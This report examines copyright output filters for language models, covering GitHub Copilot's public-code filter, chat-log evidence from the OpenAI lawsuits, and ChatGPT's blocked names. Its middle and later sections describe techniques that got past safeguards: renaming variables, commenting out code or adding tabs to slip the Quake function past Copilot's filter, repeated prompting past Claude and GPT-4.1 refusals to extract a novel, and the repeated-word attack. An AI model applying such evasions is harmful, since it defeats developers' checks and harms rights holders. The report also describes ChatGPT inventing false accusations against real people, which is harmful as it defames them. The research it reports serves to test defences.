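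These results show that some models exist for which filtering fails, though Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the models in their main proof behave in a contrived way. They argue that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often led to real attacks later. But they concede that an output filter is trivial to build if it is easy to tell whether an output is harmful. For ordinary copying it usually is easy, because a program can compare the answer with the publisher's copy of the book. It is harder for retellings, where even courts disagree about how much similarity is too much, and for dangerous advice, which may have no original to compare it with.

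MemFree misses near-verbatim copies because it only checks for exact matches. Neither paper shows that a developer can't catch such copies.

### Looser matching and its costs

To catch reworded text, a filter can match more loosely. It has to find a few stored passages that might be the source and then measure how similar they are to the answer. A developer can't just add every possible variant to the index, because there are too many. Cooper and colleagues calculate that, with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a single 50-token passage has more than a trillion variants with at most two substitutions.

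One way is to compare short runs of words. The original and altered Austen sentences each contain 21 runs of three words and share 15 of them. That makes 27 different runs in total, so the overlap is 15/27, or 56%, even though the sentences share no run of ten words. MinHash estimates this overlap from a small fingerprint of each text, which makes the comparison practical for large collections. The filter could then calculate the edit distance for the closest candidates. This should catch most misspellings and synonyms, because an isolated change affects only the few short runs that contain it.

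Similarity models turn each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. In principle, a filter could use embeddings to match a translation with its original, but this works less well for plots. According to *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models*, a 2026 paper on copyright under EU law, both embedding-based measures and n-gram overlap are poor at detecting parallels in structure or style.

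Looser matching also blocks more harmless text. News reports about the same court case resemble each other, and standard contracts resemble each other even more. Because copying is rare, even a fairly accurate filter would mostly block harmless text. Suppose that one answer in 1,000 is a reworded copy, and that a filter catches 90% of these while wrongly blocking 1% of everything else. Out of 1,000 answers, it would block about one copy and ten harmless texts. Ippolito and colleagues warned that a filter based on their own BLEU threshold could produce many false alarms. A developer could make false alarms less harmful by having the model rewrite suspicious answers instead of refusing, but rewriting can introduce errors, as it did with BloomScrub's "chemical engineer".

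He and colleagues avoid comparing texts altogether. Their method, Anchored Decoding, runs the main model alongside a "safe" model whose makers trained it only on public-domain and openly licensed text. For every token, the software combines the two models' probabilities:

combined ∝ safe^(1−w) × main^w.

The software makes the weight *w* as large as it can without moving the result too far from the safe model. If the main model gives the next word a very high probability and the safe model gives it a low one, the main model is probably reciting memorized text, so the software gives more weight to the safe model. A typo or a synonym doesn't get around this, because the method doesn't rely on a list of strings.

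In tests on the 16 novels from CopyBench, Anchored Decoding closed at least 75% of the gap in copying between the two models in all six pairings, while MemFree did so in only one. In that pairing, 53% of the factual claims in biographies written with Anchored Decoding were correct, compared with 37% for MemFree and 9% for the safe model alone. Anchored Decoding slowed text generation by about 10%. But all six copying measures compare wording, so they don't show whether the method also prevents retellings.

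Anchored Decoding can also over-block. The safe model in this pairing is small and contains little information about obscure people, so the software can treat a rare fact as a memorized passage. When He et al. tightened the limit, the biographies became less accurate. When they relaxed it, accuracy recovered quickly for famous people and more slowly for obscure ones.

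## What have the filters in code assistants shown?

Before GitHub offered a filter for Copilot, it measured how often the assistant copied code. Nearly 300 employees used Copilot in their daily work during an internal trial. GitHub (2021) compared the trial's 453,780 Python suggestions with the training data. It counted every name, number, bracket and punctuation mark as a "word", ignored spaces and line breaks, and kept any overlap of at least 60 words, or about six average lines of code. A researcher then sorted the results by hand.

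| Stage | Suggestions left |
|---|---|
| All Python suggestions | 453,780 |
| Overlap of at least 60 words with the training data | 473 |
| After removing near-repeats of another case | 185 |
| After removing repetitive sequences, standard lists and code with one obvious way to write it | 41 |

GitHub called the remaining 41 "recitations". That is one for every ten weeks of Copilot use by a programmer (95% confidence interval 7 to 13 weeks), or about one in 11,000 suggestions.

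All 41 passages occurred in at least ten files of public code, and 35 occurred in more than a hundred. In one case Copilot suggested starting an empty file with the GNU General Public License, which had appeared about 700,000 times in its training data. Recitations mostly came at the start of a file, where the model had little of the programmer's code to continue. GitHub later changed Copilot so it makes no suggestions until a file has some content.

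The study probably undercounts copying, because one renamed variable interrupts a matching run of words. It covered only one programming language and developers at GitHub and Microsoft. But it gives a reasonable estimate of how often programmers who aren't trying to extract code receive a long, exact copy of distinctive code.

Armin Ronacher's demonstration with the Quake function followed within days. *GitHub Copilot and open source laundering* acknowledges that the prompt was deliberately suggestive, since few functions begin with `float Q_`, but argues that an unlucky description in plain English could have the same effect. The example was embarrassing because the Quake code is under version 2 of the GNU General Public License, a "copyleft" licence. In *Is GitHub a derivative work of GPL'd software?*, sircmpwn, who discloses having founded a competitor of GitHub, explains that anyone who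 builds on copyleft code has to publish the new work under the same terms. A company that pasted the function into a closed product could therefore break the licence without knowing it. Copilot had also attached the wrong licence, so even a careful programmer who followed the notice would have followed the wrong terms.

### Blocking matches

In 2022 GitHub added a setting that blocks suggestions matching public code. Salva describes the procedure in *How GitHub Copilot handles data*. Software removes all whitespace from a suggestion of more than about 150 characters and looks it up in an index of the public code on GitHub. If it finds a match, it discards the suggestion and moves on to the next one in the queue.

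Copilot handles secrets differently, by cutting off any response that contains an email address, an IP address or a password written into the code. It can recognize many of these by their form, so it doesn't need a list of real ones. This avoids the leak that Debenedetti and colleagues demonstrated with private keys, where the filter's index revealed the keys.

Salva puts the share of suggestions that match public code at about 1%, far more than the recitation study found. The trial produced over 1,100 suggestions per programmer per week, so a 1% rate would mean about eleven matches a week, compared with one recitation in ten weeks. The figures count different things, because a match of 150 characters is probably shorter than 60 "words" and nobody has removed the ordinary code from Salva's figure by hand. In the recitation study, 144 of the 185 distinct overlaps were ordinary code, so most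 of what the filter blocks is probably harmless, although a programmer loses little if the next suggestion is just as good.

The first prominent complaint about the filter concerned code it let through. According to DevClass, Tim Davis, a computer scientist at Texas A&M University, had set Copilot to block matching code. When he typed the comment `//sparse matrix transpose` into an empty part of a C++ file, Copilot's top suggestion closely followed his own published code, including the comments, but omitted the licence. Alex Graveley, the GitHub engineer who invented Copilot, replied that the code was "similar, but different" and that the problem was hard.

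Ryan, a member of the Copilot product team, offered two other theories about a complaint of this kind. Copilot takes context from open files in the same project, so it may have copied the programmer's local code. Or the code may occur many times in public repositories, where programmers publish their projects online. The first theory doesn't fit the Davis case well, because another developer got similar results. The second explains why the model had learned the code, but not why the filter let it through. Graveley's answer explains the filter's behavior better, although GitHub said at the time that the filter would catch a "match or near match".

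### Getting the Quake function past the filter

Ippolito and colleagues tested Copilot's filter with blocking switched on. When they prompted Copilot with the usual first line of the Quake function, the output stopped one line before the constant 0x5f3759df. With two small changes to the prompt, Copilot produced the rest of the function.

One version of the prompt started the line with `#`, which marks a comment in Python. The Quake function is written in C, which doesn't use `#` for comments, but Copilot still wrote out the entire function as `#` comments. A programmer would only need to delete the `#` signs to recover the code.

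The other version used French names (`nombre` for `number` and `trois_moitie` for `threehalfs`), and Copilot used them throughout. The output contained the constant and the same sequence of calculations, but the function was called `Q_sqrt` and its last line multiplied the result by `nombre`, so it returned the square root instead of one divided by the square root. Spanish names also worked, and so did putting an underscore in front of the original names.

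These prompts are easy to write, but Ippolito and colleagues found that Copilot's output sometimes got past the filter without them, when they gave it only the beginning of a widely copied text. In the notice of the GNU General Public License, Copilot wrote "redistribut" for "redistribute" and put some words in capitals. In a passage of Amazon's code, it got part of a long name wrong. Elsewhere it changed the number of spaces, which surprised the researchers because GitHub's documentation stated that the filter ignores whitespace. They suspected that the model had replaced tabs with spaces, and they could get the Quake function through by adding tabs at the start of each line.

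The paper shows only examples, so it doesn't measure how often Copilot's output accidentally got past the filter. Copilot's models and index have also changed since the tests. The French names are still a good test case, because nothing in GitHub's later descriptions suggests that the filter ignores variable names.

### Showing the source

The 2021 study ended by proposing that Copilot tell programmers when it was quoting, so that they could credit the source or decide not to use the code. Its author pointed out that people who recite a poem know they are quoting. GitHub introduced blocking first, but ITPro's *GitHub debuts Copilot tool making it easier to give credit to developers* reports that Ryan Salva, then a vice president at GitHub, conceded in November 2022 that blocking "doesn't address all use cases".

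In August 2023 GitHub began a private trial of *code referencing*. It uses the same search, but lets the programmer see any matching code, the repositories that contain it and their licences. GitHub said a programmer might prefer this to blocking in order to learn from the original project, credit its author, or use the whole library instead of copying a piece of it. Users could still choose to block matches. GitHub later made the feature generally available for code completions and for Copilot Chat, where programmers ask questions in ordinary language.

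A list of matches doesn't always identify the right licence. GitHub found that matching code often appears in dozens or hundreds of repositories, sometimes under conflicting licences. In the sample log in GitHub's instructions, a common beginner's exercise, FizzBuzz, matches two files, one under the GNU General Public License and one with no licence that the software could find. The log doesn't show who wrote the code first, or whether the model learned from either file. For a function as widely copied as Quake's, the list could easily include copies with the original notice removed.

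Code referencing misses the same altered copies as blocking, because both depend on the same search. If Copilot reproduces code with the variables renamed, the programmer sees no reference and may therefore think the code is original.

GitHub also made the search available through Azure AI Content Safety, a Microsoft service that developers can use to screen the output of their own AI systems. Few developers could build the index themselves, since GitHub describes searching billions of files in 10 to 20 milliseconds. But the service will miss matches to any code that GitHub's index doesn't include.

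### What the search covers now

According to GitHub's current documentation, the filter compares each suggestion, together with about 150 characters of surrounding code, against an index of all public repositories on GitHub's website. Because the surrounding code counts, a short suggestion can match if it completes a longer copied passage. GitHub now says that less than 1% of suggestions match.

The index leaves out several kinds of code:

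- **Private repositories and code outside GitHub.** If a model learned a function from a textbook or another hosting site, the search can find it only if somebody has also put it in a public repository on GitHub.
- **New code.** GitHub refreshes the index every few months, so the latest changes may be missing.
- **Deleted code.** If the owner removed a repository before GitHub built the current index, its code may not be there.

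The filter's most troubling gap is deleted code. If a company publishes code by mistake and then takes it down, a model trained while the code was public may have memorized it, but the filter no longer has a copy to compare with. To close this gap, GitHub would have to keep an index of code that the owners wanted to withdraw.

Refreshing the index regularly has a side benefit. If GitHub updates the index separately from the model, the test that Debenedetti and colleagues used to date Copilot's training data would mainly reveal the date of the last index update.

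Coverage also depends on which Copilot product someone uses. Code referencing works in the editors Visual Studio, Visual Studio Code and JetBrains, on GitHub's website, and in the cloud agent, which does programming tasks on its own. But GitHub's *Supported surfaces for policies* marks two places where the public-code setting works only in an "annotate mode", which shows references to matching code but can't block it. In November 2025, Microsoft employee jorgebalderas (2025) wrote in *Demystifying GitHub Copilot Security Controls* that the duplicate filter did not apply to the coding agent. The current documentation describes links to matching code in the agent's session logs.

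A reference in a log is weaker protection than one beside a suggestion. When Copilot completes a few lines in an editor, the programmer decides whether to accept them. An agent can write many files before anyone looks at them, and the reviewer has to know that the log exists and open it. Even in the editor, references for inline suggestions appear only in a log, and only after the programmer accepts them. Copilot doesn't check code the programmer wrote or suggestions the programmer changed.

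### Code as a test case for matching

Code suits a matching filter better than most text does. Much of what Copilot learned from is public code that GitHub hosts, so GitHub can index it without buying books or negotiating with publishers. Repositories often include licences that set the terms for using the code. Many projects had copied the passages that Copilot recited in 2021, so an index is likely to contain at least one copy even if the original is gone.

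But code is also unusually easy to disguise, because a program works as well as before when its variables are renamed, whereas readers notice when a novel's characters get new names. A programmer could even change the French names in the Quake function back with an editor command that renames a variable everywhere at once.

If GitHub replaced all names with placeholders before searching, the filter would catch copied code with French names, but unrelated code would also look more alike. Thousands of programmers have written a loop that adds up a list of numbers, and many of those loops are identical without the names. The filter already matches a lot of ordinary code even when it compares names. GitHub would probably have to require longer matches to limit false alarms, and the filter would then miss shorter copies. It would also have to do the extra work within a few milliseconds.

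Rewriting a match is riskier in code than in prose. A token changed by MemFree might leave a sentence odd but readable, while one wrong symbol in a program can stop it from running or, worse, change its result without warning. Copilot avoids this problem by discarding the matching suggestion.

### Who bears the legal risk

For a business, the setting also affects legal protection. GitHub offers *indemnity* to customers on its Business and Enterprise plans, meaning it takes on legal responsibility if somebody claims that a Copilot suggestion infringes their rights. When GitHub released code referencing, it confirmed that this protection applied to customers who blocked matches, and extended it to those who allowed matches if they complied with the licences shown. jorgebalderas describes the protection as covering suggestions that the customer has not modified.

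Microsoft's own training material, *Explore contractual protections in GitHub Copilot and disabling matching public code*, is stricter and presents blocking as a requirement for indemnity. Customers can't safely rely on either description, because the contract has since changed. According to ConductAtlas, which records companies' terms, GitHub retired its Copilot product terms on March 5, 2026, and a different document now covers new subscriptions and renewals.

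The arrangement GitHub announced protected customers who switched on blocking, even if the filter missed a copy. Companies therefore have a good reason to use the filter whether or not it catches renamed code. The arrangement doesn't help programmers like Davis, whose code may still appear without credit.

### Doe v. GitHub

Programmers who had published code on GitHub sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI in 2022, alleging that Copilot reproduced their code without "copyright management information", such as an author's name or a licence notice. They relied on a part of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act that forbids removing this information. Many open-source licences also require anyone who reuses the code to keep it.

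The programmers who sued over Copilot alleged that it produced modified copies more often than verbatim ones. In 2024 Judge Jon Tigar ruled that the DMCA provision applied only to identical copies and dismissed the claim because the complaint had not plausibly alleged any, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Tigar dismisses DMCA claims for CMI in Doe 1 v. GitHub* (2024). Under his reading, the provision did not cover the altered copies that an exact-match filter misses.

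A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal on September 16, 2026, though it accepted that the programmers faced a substantial enough risk of injury to bring the claim. Writing for the court in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc*, Miller (2026) explained that Copilot creates a new work that never had the notice, rather than removing the notice from an existing copy. On that reasoning, even a word-for-word recitation would not seem to violate the provision, so a better filter would have made no difference to this claim.

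The appeal concerned only the claim about copyright notices, so the judges did not decide whether Copilot's output infringes copyright. They also did not consider whether training Copilot had itself removed the notices, because the programmers had forfeited that argument. Miller records two other claims in the complaint, both for breach of contract, which Tigar had allowed to continue.

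## How often do chatbots reproduce training text despite their safeguards?

GitHub could count how often Copilot copied because it ran the trial itself. For general chatbots such as ChatGPT, outsiders long had only the companies' assurances that copying was rare and demonstrations in which someone coaxed a passage out of the model. That changed when the *New York Times* and other publishers and authors sued OpenAI and Microsoft, and the companies had to hand over millions of real conversations. Experts for both sides searched these for copied text and found very little. But when experts and researchers deliberately tried to extract text, they got much more.

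### Copies in everyday conversations

The main sample is 20 million ChatGPT conversations with users' identities removed. OpenAI's *Defendants’ Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), a brief of September 4, reports that the company's expert searched the sample for the publishers' articles and found 24 instances of verbatim regurgitation, a rate of 0.00012%. OpenAI relied on the same figure in October, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026).

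At that rate, a billion conversations would contain about 1,200 copied passages. The estimate rests on only 24 cases, so sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 770 to 1,790. OpenAI says over a billion people use its models. If each had one conversation a week, ChatGPT would copy from these publishers about 1,200 times a week.

The copied passages are short. The longest that OpenAI mentions ran to 29 and 43 words, while the standard research test requires about 37.

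The search covered only the articles in the lawsuit. They number more than 10.8 million, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*, but are a small part of what the models learned from. The rate is also an average over all conversations, most of which have nothing to do with old news. OpenAI itself argues that people don't use ChatGPT to get copies of old articles. The rate may therefore be very different when a user does ask for one.

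According to OpenAI, the publishers' own experts found similarly low rates: 0.00011% for the *Times* and the Daily News group, 0.00002% for the technology publisher Ziff Davis, 0.000008% for the Center for Investigative Reporting and 0.000002% for *The Intercept*. The last figure equals one in 50 million conversations, so that expert must have searched more than the main sample. In July 2025, before the publishers received the logs, they and their expert had expected a higher rate, estimating that 0.001% to 0.006% of outputs would contain relevant content, according to a court letter from OpenAI (2025). That would be 200 to 1,200 cases in 20 million, although "relevant" content can include much more than verbatim copies.

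In a separate brief about the authors' claims, OpenAI (2026) reports that the expert searched the same conversations for 212 books and found 14 passages, this time including near-verbatim copies. Twelve of the passages had 32 words or fewer, and the other two had 67 and 122. The authors' side searched 108 million conversations and found 31 passages.

Microsoft handed over 8.2 million conversations with its Copilot chatbot, which is a different product from GitHub's programming assistant of the same name. An expert hired by the publishers searched the conversations for news content. Microsoft reports the expert's count and another count for the authors' books, according to Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Microsoft says Copilot chat logs undercut New York Times copyright claims*.

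| Conversations | Text searched for | What counted as a match | Matches | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 million, ChatGPT | News articles | Verbatim regurgitation | 24 | 0.00012% |
| 20 million, ChatGPT | 212 books | Verbatim or near-verbatim regurgitation | 14 | 0.00007% |
| 8.2 million, Copilot | News used to ground answers | At least 16 words in common | 59,545 | 0.73% |
| 8.2 million, Copilot | 212 books | At least 30 matching words | 24 | 0.0003% |

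The rate for news in Copilot is about 6,000 times the rate in ChatGPT, but the two rates measure different things. According to Microsoft, the Copilot conversations all mentioned the publishers' websites, which made matches more likely. Sixteen words is also a low threshold for a match, since a politician's quotation can be that long and appear in every report of a speech. An expert for the Center for Investigative Reporting looked for copying from the Center's work and found 51 cases of what Microsoft called "substantial overlap".

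The biggest difference is grounding. Before answering a question about the news, Copilot can search the web and give the pages it finds to the model. If the answer then repeats a sentence from one of these pages, the model has copied it from its prompt, and the sentence need not be in its weights. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining regurgitation*, points out that copying from the prompt and copying from the weights look identical to the reader. An output filter can block both, but unlearning or cleaner training data would not stop the model from copying a page in its prompt. ChatGPT can browse the web too, so some of the matches in its logs may also have come from live pages.

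### Shorter overlaps

Copying looks common when shorter matches are counted. In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024) gave popular chatbots harmless tasks, such as writing a letter or a tutorial, and counted every stretch of at least 50 characters that also appeared on the web. For some kinds of task, these stretches made up as much as 15% of the text. In the worst cases, the entire answer was already online. Texts that people wrote for the same tasks overlapped with the web far less.

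Fifty characters is only about nine words, so many of these overlaps must be stock phrases that nobody owns. But people use stock phrases too, and the models' text overlaps more than theirs, which suggests that models reuse memorized wording even when nobody wants them to. Aerni and colleagues found that better prompts reduced the overlap on average but did not prevent the worst cases. A filter strict enough to catch all of these overlaps would interfere with a large share of ordinary answers. The counts in the lawsuits leave out most of these overlaps.

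### Is the sample reliable?

The publishers dispute the sample behind OpenAI's 24 cases. In a July motion, the News Plaintiffs (2026) allege that OpenAI deleted billions of conversations after the first lawsuit and kept deleting them after the court ordered it to stop. They say that deletions and processing errors removed about a tenth of the conversations they had selected for the sample, and that OpenAI substituted others. In their view, the substitutes under-represent conversations in which ChatGPT fetched pages from the web. They asked the court to bar OpenAI from using the sample and to accept as fact that ChatGPT reproduced their work systematically.

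OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri called the allegations "blatantly false", according to the Associated Press' *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026). PPC Land reports that the motion was still pending in September.

Losing a tenth of the sample probably could not hide widespread copying. If the missing conversations contained copied passages ten times as often as the rest, the true rate would be 0.9 + (0.1 × 10) = 1.9 times the reported one, still only about one conversation in 440,000.

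Redaction could matter more, because a redaction in the middle of a copied sentence breaks an exact match just as a changed word does. To protect users' privacy, OpenAI ran the sample through an AI tool that blacked out 19 billion items, and the magistrate judge, Ona Wang, called the result unusable. OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions in January 2026, but the publishers say it still hides some of their names and web addresses and hampers their searches. An expert who searched only for exact matches would also have missed reworded copies, which made up as much as half of the copying in Ippolito and colleagues' tests.

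The sample covers the consumer version of ChatGPT, but not the programming interface that other companies use to build on OpenAI's models. The publishers allege that OpenAI destroyed virtually all of the interface's logs.

### What did the filter contribute?

OpenAI describes four safeguards against regurgitation. It removes duplicates from the training data, adjusts the training process to discourage memorization, and trains the finished model to refuse requests for copyrighted text. As a last resort, a Bloom filter screens the output as the model generates it. OpenAI considered it infeasible to check answers against all of its training data, so it indexed only the passages that tests showed its models were especially likely to regurgitate. This keeps the index small, but the filter can't block passages that the tests missed.

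OpenAI calls these measures "highly effective", both separately and together. The chat logs can't confirm that for any one of them, because they contain only the answers that users received. The number of copies depends on two unknowns:

copies = conversations that would lead to a copy × share that the safeguards miss.

The 24 copies in the logs of 20 million conversations don't show how well the filter works. The logs would contain the same 24 whether the filter had stopped 99.9% of 24,000 copies or none at all.

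In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce two more collections, of 78 million and 10 million conversations, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that these conversations date from before OpenAI introduced its filter, so comparing them with the main sample might seem to help. Together with that sample they make 108 million conversations, presumably the set the authors' side searched.

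The rate of alleged copying was lower before the filter than in the main sample, but this does not show that the filter increased copying. PPC Land reports that the parties' opening expert reports in the news cases listed 68 alleged regurgitations in 108 million conversations. If these include the 24 from the main sample, the older 88 million conversations account for the other 44. That is about 0.5 per million before the filter, against 1.2 per million in the main sample. Much besides the filter differed between the two groups. Different experts used different rules, OpenAI changed its models, and the publishers say that the older collections contain no conversations in which ChatGPT fetched web pages.

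To measure the filter's effect, OpenAI would have to run the same model on the same prompts with and without it, or count how often the filter blocks something and check how many of those blocks were justified. OpenAI's witness Vinnie Monaco testified that he had reviewed metrics on filter hits, but the figures are not public.

The harm done by the remaining copies depends partly on whether users recognize the source. OpenAI's expert reviewed the 68 alleged cases and judged that the source would have been obvious to the user in 63. If the expert is right, few of these users were like a programmer who receives the Quake function without knowing where it came from. However, this is the opinion of an expert hired by one side.

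### What the court record establishes about Project Giraffe

Monaco was testifying about Project Giraffe, an internal OpenAI project on regurgitation. Moreno (2026) reports in *Judge Seeks Clarity On OpenAI's 'Project Giraffe' For IP Suit* that the plaintiffs describe it as an effort to identify and block infringing outputs. Most of what the public has heard about it comes from one side of the case.

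The court's findings concern the testimony more than the project. Monaco was supposed to answer on OpenAI's behalf, but Wang (2026), in *Opinion & Order Re*, found him insufficiently prepared and found that the company's lawyers had impeded the questioning with repeated objections. Monaco said "don't know" more than 40 times. Wang postponed a decision on sanctions, and the parties agreed to a second session.

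According to the testimony she quotes, the project has its own source code and meeting notes, has run for a long time, and has involved many people, including members of OpenAI's legal team. Wang also summarizes the plaintiffs' complaint that Monaco could not say whether the filter contained *Times* articles, or what it contained beyond "the first few sentences" of something redacted in the public version of the order. That summary is not a finding about what the filter contains.

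If the index covered only the openings of texts, it would stop a user who asks for an article from the beginning, but it would be much less useful against someone who pastes in the first paragraph and asks for the next.

OpenAI has confirmed in its brief that it built a Bloom filter and filled it with passages its models tended to regurgitate. Citing Monaco's second session, the publishers also allege that OpenAI began the work in May 2022, before it released ChatGPT, and developed tools to find their articles in its training data. They say it kept the passages its models were likely to regurgitate, discarded the rest, and by June 2023 had gathered the 78 million conversations to test against. They also accuse OpenAI of telling the court for two years that it had no practical way to run such searches. Much of the supporting testimony is blacked out in the public version of their motion.

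The publishers allege that OpenAI searched for their articles, and they take the search as proof that OpenAI hid evidence. But a careful developer would also run such a search, because building a list of passages to block requires first finding out which ones the model reproduces.

### Tests designed to extract text

Experts for both sides also tried to make the models regurgitate. OpenAI's expert sent prompts about 710 randomly chosen articles, received more than 68,000 answers, and found no regurgitation. The expert then tried adversarial prompts, which are designed to get around a model's safeguards, on 19 articles. After more than 9,400 prompts, the models had reproduced an average of 2.3% of the articles' text.

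Experts for the *Times*, the Daily News group and Ziff Davis ran a far larger test, with over 250 million prompts. They had access to unreleased GPT models and to settings that ordinary ChatGPT users can't change. According to OpenAI's summary, they recovered parts of fewer than 2.6% of the articles and, on average, less than 4.4% of the text of each of those articles.

These small percentages apply to millions of articles. The *Times* alone is suing over 6,030,928, so a rate of 2.5% would mean that the experts recovered pieces of about 150,000 of them. Each piece would be short, since 4.4% of a 1,000-word article is 44 words.

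The authors' expert got much longer passages across 5.3 million prompts, most of which contained text from the books and told the model to continue it word for word. The longest unbroken copy was 1,899 words of *A Game of Thrones*, which OpenAI points out is only 0.62% of the book. That copy is 15 times the length of the longest book passage that OpenAI's expert found in the 20 million everyday conversations. The weights evidently hold much longer passages than those that appear in ordinary conversations.

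### Whole books from four chatbots

These expert tests covered older OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o mini. Between mid-August and mid-September 2025, Ahmed and colleagues tested a later OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, along with Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3. They used the companies' public programming interfaces, so they could see the models' answers but not their probabilities.

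In the first stage of the test, the researchers gave a model the opening of a book, usually a sentence or two, and asked it to continue word for word. If the answer contained an unbroken verbatim run at least 60% as long as the target passage, they moved to the second stage and kept asking for more until the model refused or reached the end of the book, or until they had made a set number of requests. They then calculated what share of the book the model had reproduced in long, near-verbatim blocks, excluding short matches because these could occur by chance.

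The table gives the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

| Model | Share of the book recovered | Attempts needed to get past a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 258 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | none |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | none |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 5,179 |

Gemini and Grok complied with the plain request. Claude and GPT-4.1 refused at first, so the researchers kept trying until a request succeeded. Once Claude's refusal training had failed, Claude reproduced nearly the whole book, so that training was the only real obstacle. GPT-4.1 refused again at the end of the first chapter. A safeguard that checks only at the start of a conversation therefore protects much less than one that keeps checking. The experiment can't establish whether GPT-4.1's second refusal came from the model's training or from a filter around it.

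The table shows one run per model, with different settings for each, so it does not rank the models. Ahmed and colleagues do not claim to have extracted as much as possible. Harry Potter is an extreme case. They tried 11 books that are still in copyright, and most experiments recovered 10% or less. From Claude they extracted almost all of two of those books and of two older ones that are out of copyright. They had mainly chosen books that an open-weight Llama model was already known to have memorized heavily, so they would probably have recovered even less of an average novel.

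The cost of extraction limits the practical harm, at least for some models. Rijo reports that extracting a book from Claude cost between $55 and $135, far more than a paperback costs. Extracting Harry Potter cost $8.16 from Grok and $2.44 from Gemini.

Ahmed and colleagues notified the four companies on September 9, 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. By late November, Anthropic no longer offered Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its chat app. On December 9, the method still worked on some systems. The percentages show that in 2025 four leading companies were selling access to models that contained most of a famous novel, or at least a chapter of it. Newer models have since superseded all four, so the percentages do not describe the chatbots people use now.

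Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced three-quarters of a Harry Potter novel on request, even though Google has a check meant to prevent this. Developers had complained that the check, the "RECITATION" stop, blocked harmless work. Either it did not apply to these requests, or it missed many pages of one of the best-known books in the world.

### The repeated-word attack of 2023

An earlier case shows how a company can stop one way of extracting text while the text stays in the model. In November 2023, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues reported in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* that when they told ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever, it did so for a while and then produced unrelated text, some of it copied from its training data. Rijo reports that ChatGPT copied text from its training data at 150 times the normal rate.

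This probably happened because the training that turned the model into a chatbot used examples of conversations, and a page filled with one repeated word looks like none of them. The model therefore continued the text, as it had originally been trained to do. The chatbot training had suppressed the memorized passages without removing them.

Within days of publication, the news site 404 Media reported that ChatGPT was answering such requests with a warning that they might break its rules. This patch blocks only one kind of prompt. Nasr and colleagues had distinguished between an exploit, which a company can easily block, and the weakness behind it, which is that the model has memorized its training data and can be pushed out of its usual behaviour.

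A year later, Freeman, Rippe and colleagues tried to recover the articles that the *Times* had listed in its complaint (*Exploring Memorization and Copyright Violation in Frontier LLMs*, 2024). They could not reproduce the near-exact copies, about 2,000 characters long, that the newspaper had presented. They suggest that OpenAI's models had since changed, or that the complaint left out part of the method. They also found that both GPT and Claude models used refusal training and output filters to prevent verbatim copying.

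GPT-4 still reproduced more of the *Times* articles listed in the complaint than of other *Times* articles. In the simplest of the three tests, the longest stretch that its answer shared with the original averaged 65 characters for articles from the complaint and 33 for the others. These averages leave out answers that the model refused to give or that a filter blocked. Sixty-five characters is about a dozen words, too few to replace reading the article. After they got past the refusals, Freeman and colleagues found OpenAI's models less prone to reproducing training text than those of Anthropic, Meta and Mistral. OpenAI's safeguards, or its changes to the models, had clearly made long copies harder to get.

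## Can a list of banned words stop harmful or false statements?

A false story about a living person has no original text for a filter to match, and dangerous instructions can be worded in countless ways. To block such content with a list of strings, a developer has to choose a string that tends to appear alongside it, such as the person's name.

### The names that stopped ChatGPT

In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT could not write "David Mayer". It showed an error message and ended the conversation. Users soon found five other names that caused the same error. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) attributes the errors to a hard-coded filter that stops the model's output before it reaches the user. The names caused no errors in OpenAI's programming interface, so the model itself could write them. According to 404 Media, even a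 request to read "reyam divad" from right to left produced the error. That prompt doesn't contain the name, so the filter must have been checking the answers.

OpenAI unblocked "David Mayer" within days and said one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake. The tool was meant to protect people's privacy, according to The New York Times' *Why Wouldn’t ChatGPT Say This Dead Professor’s Name?* (2024). OpenAI would not discuss the other names. A spokesman said only that ChatGPT may sometimes withhold information about people for privacy reasons.

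Only some of the names had an obvious link to an earlier complaint. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* gives the likely reason why Scorza's name was banned.

| Name | Who | Known or likely reason for the block |
|---|---|---|
| Brian Hood | Australian mayor | Threatened to sue OpenAI over a false claim that he had gone to prison for bribery |
| Jonathan Turley | American law professor | Wrote in 2023 that ChatGPT had invented a sexual harassment accusation against him |
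| Guido Scorza | Member of Italy's data protection authority | Probably a request to delete his data under European privacy law |
| Jonathan Zittrain | Harvard law professor | None known; he says he made no request |
| David Faber | American television presenter | None known |
| David Mayer | Many people | A mistake, according to OpenAI |

Hood had in fact exposed corporate misconduct as a whistleblower. Ars Technica reports that the dispute ended in April 2023, when OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements. By mid-2023, ChatGPT was failing whenever his name came up, so users couldn't get the true story from it either.

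A name filter inside ChatGPT does not affect other products that use the same model. In *Ghosted by ChatGPT*, Turley (2024) recalls that ChatGPT's accusation against him involved a trip to Alaska that never took place and a law school where he had never taught, and that it cited a Washington Post article that did not exist. When the newspaper investigated, it found that Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, repeated the accusation.

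Turley believes that the blocked people were all subjects of false stories. But the press reports mention no such story about Zittrain or Faber, and Ars Technica found that ChatGPT could still write the name of Mark Walters, who had sued OpenAI for defamation. A complaint evidently did not always lead to a block, and some people were blocked without complaining.

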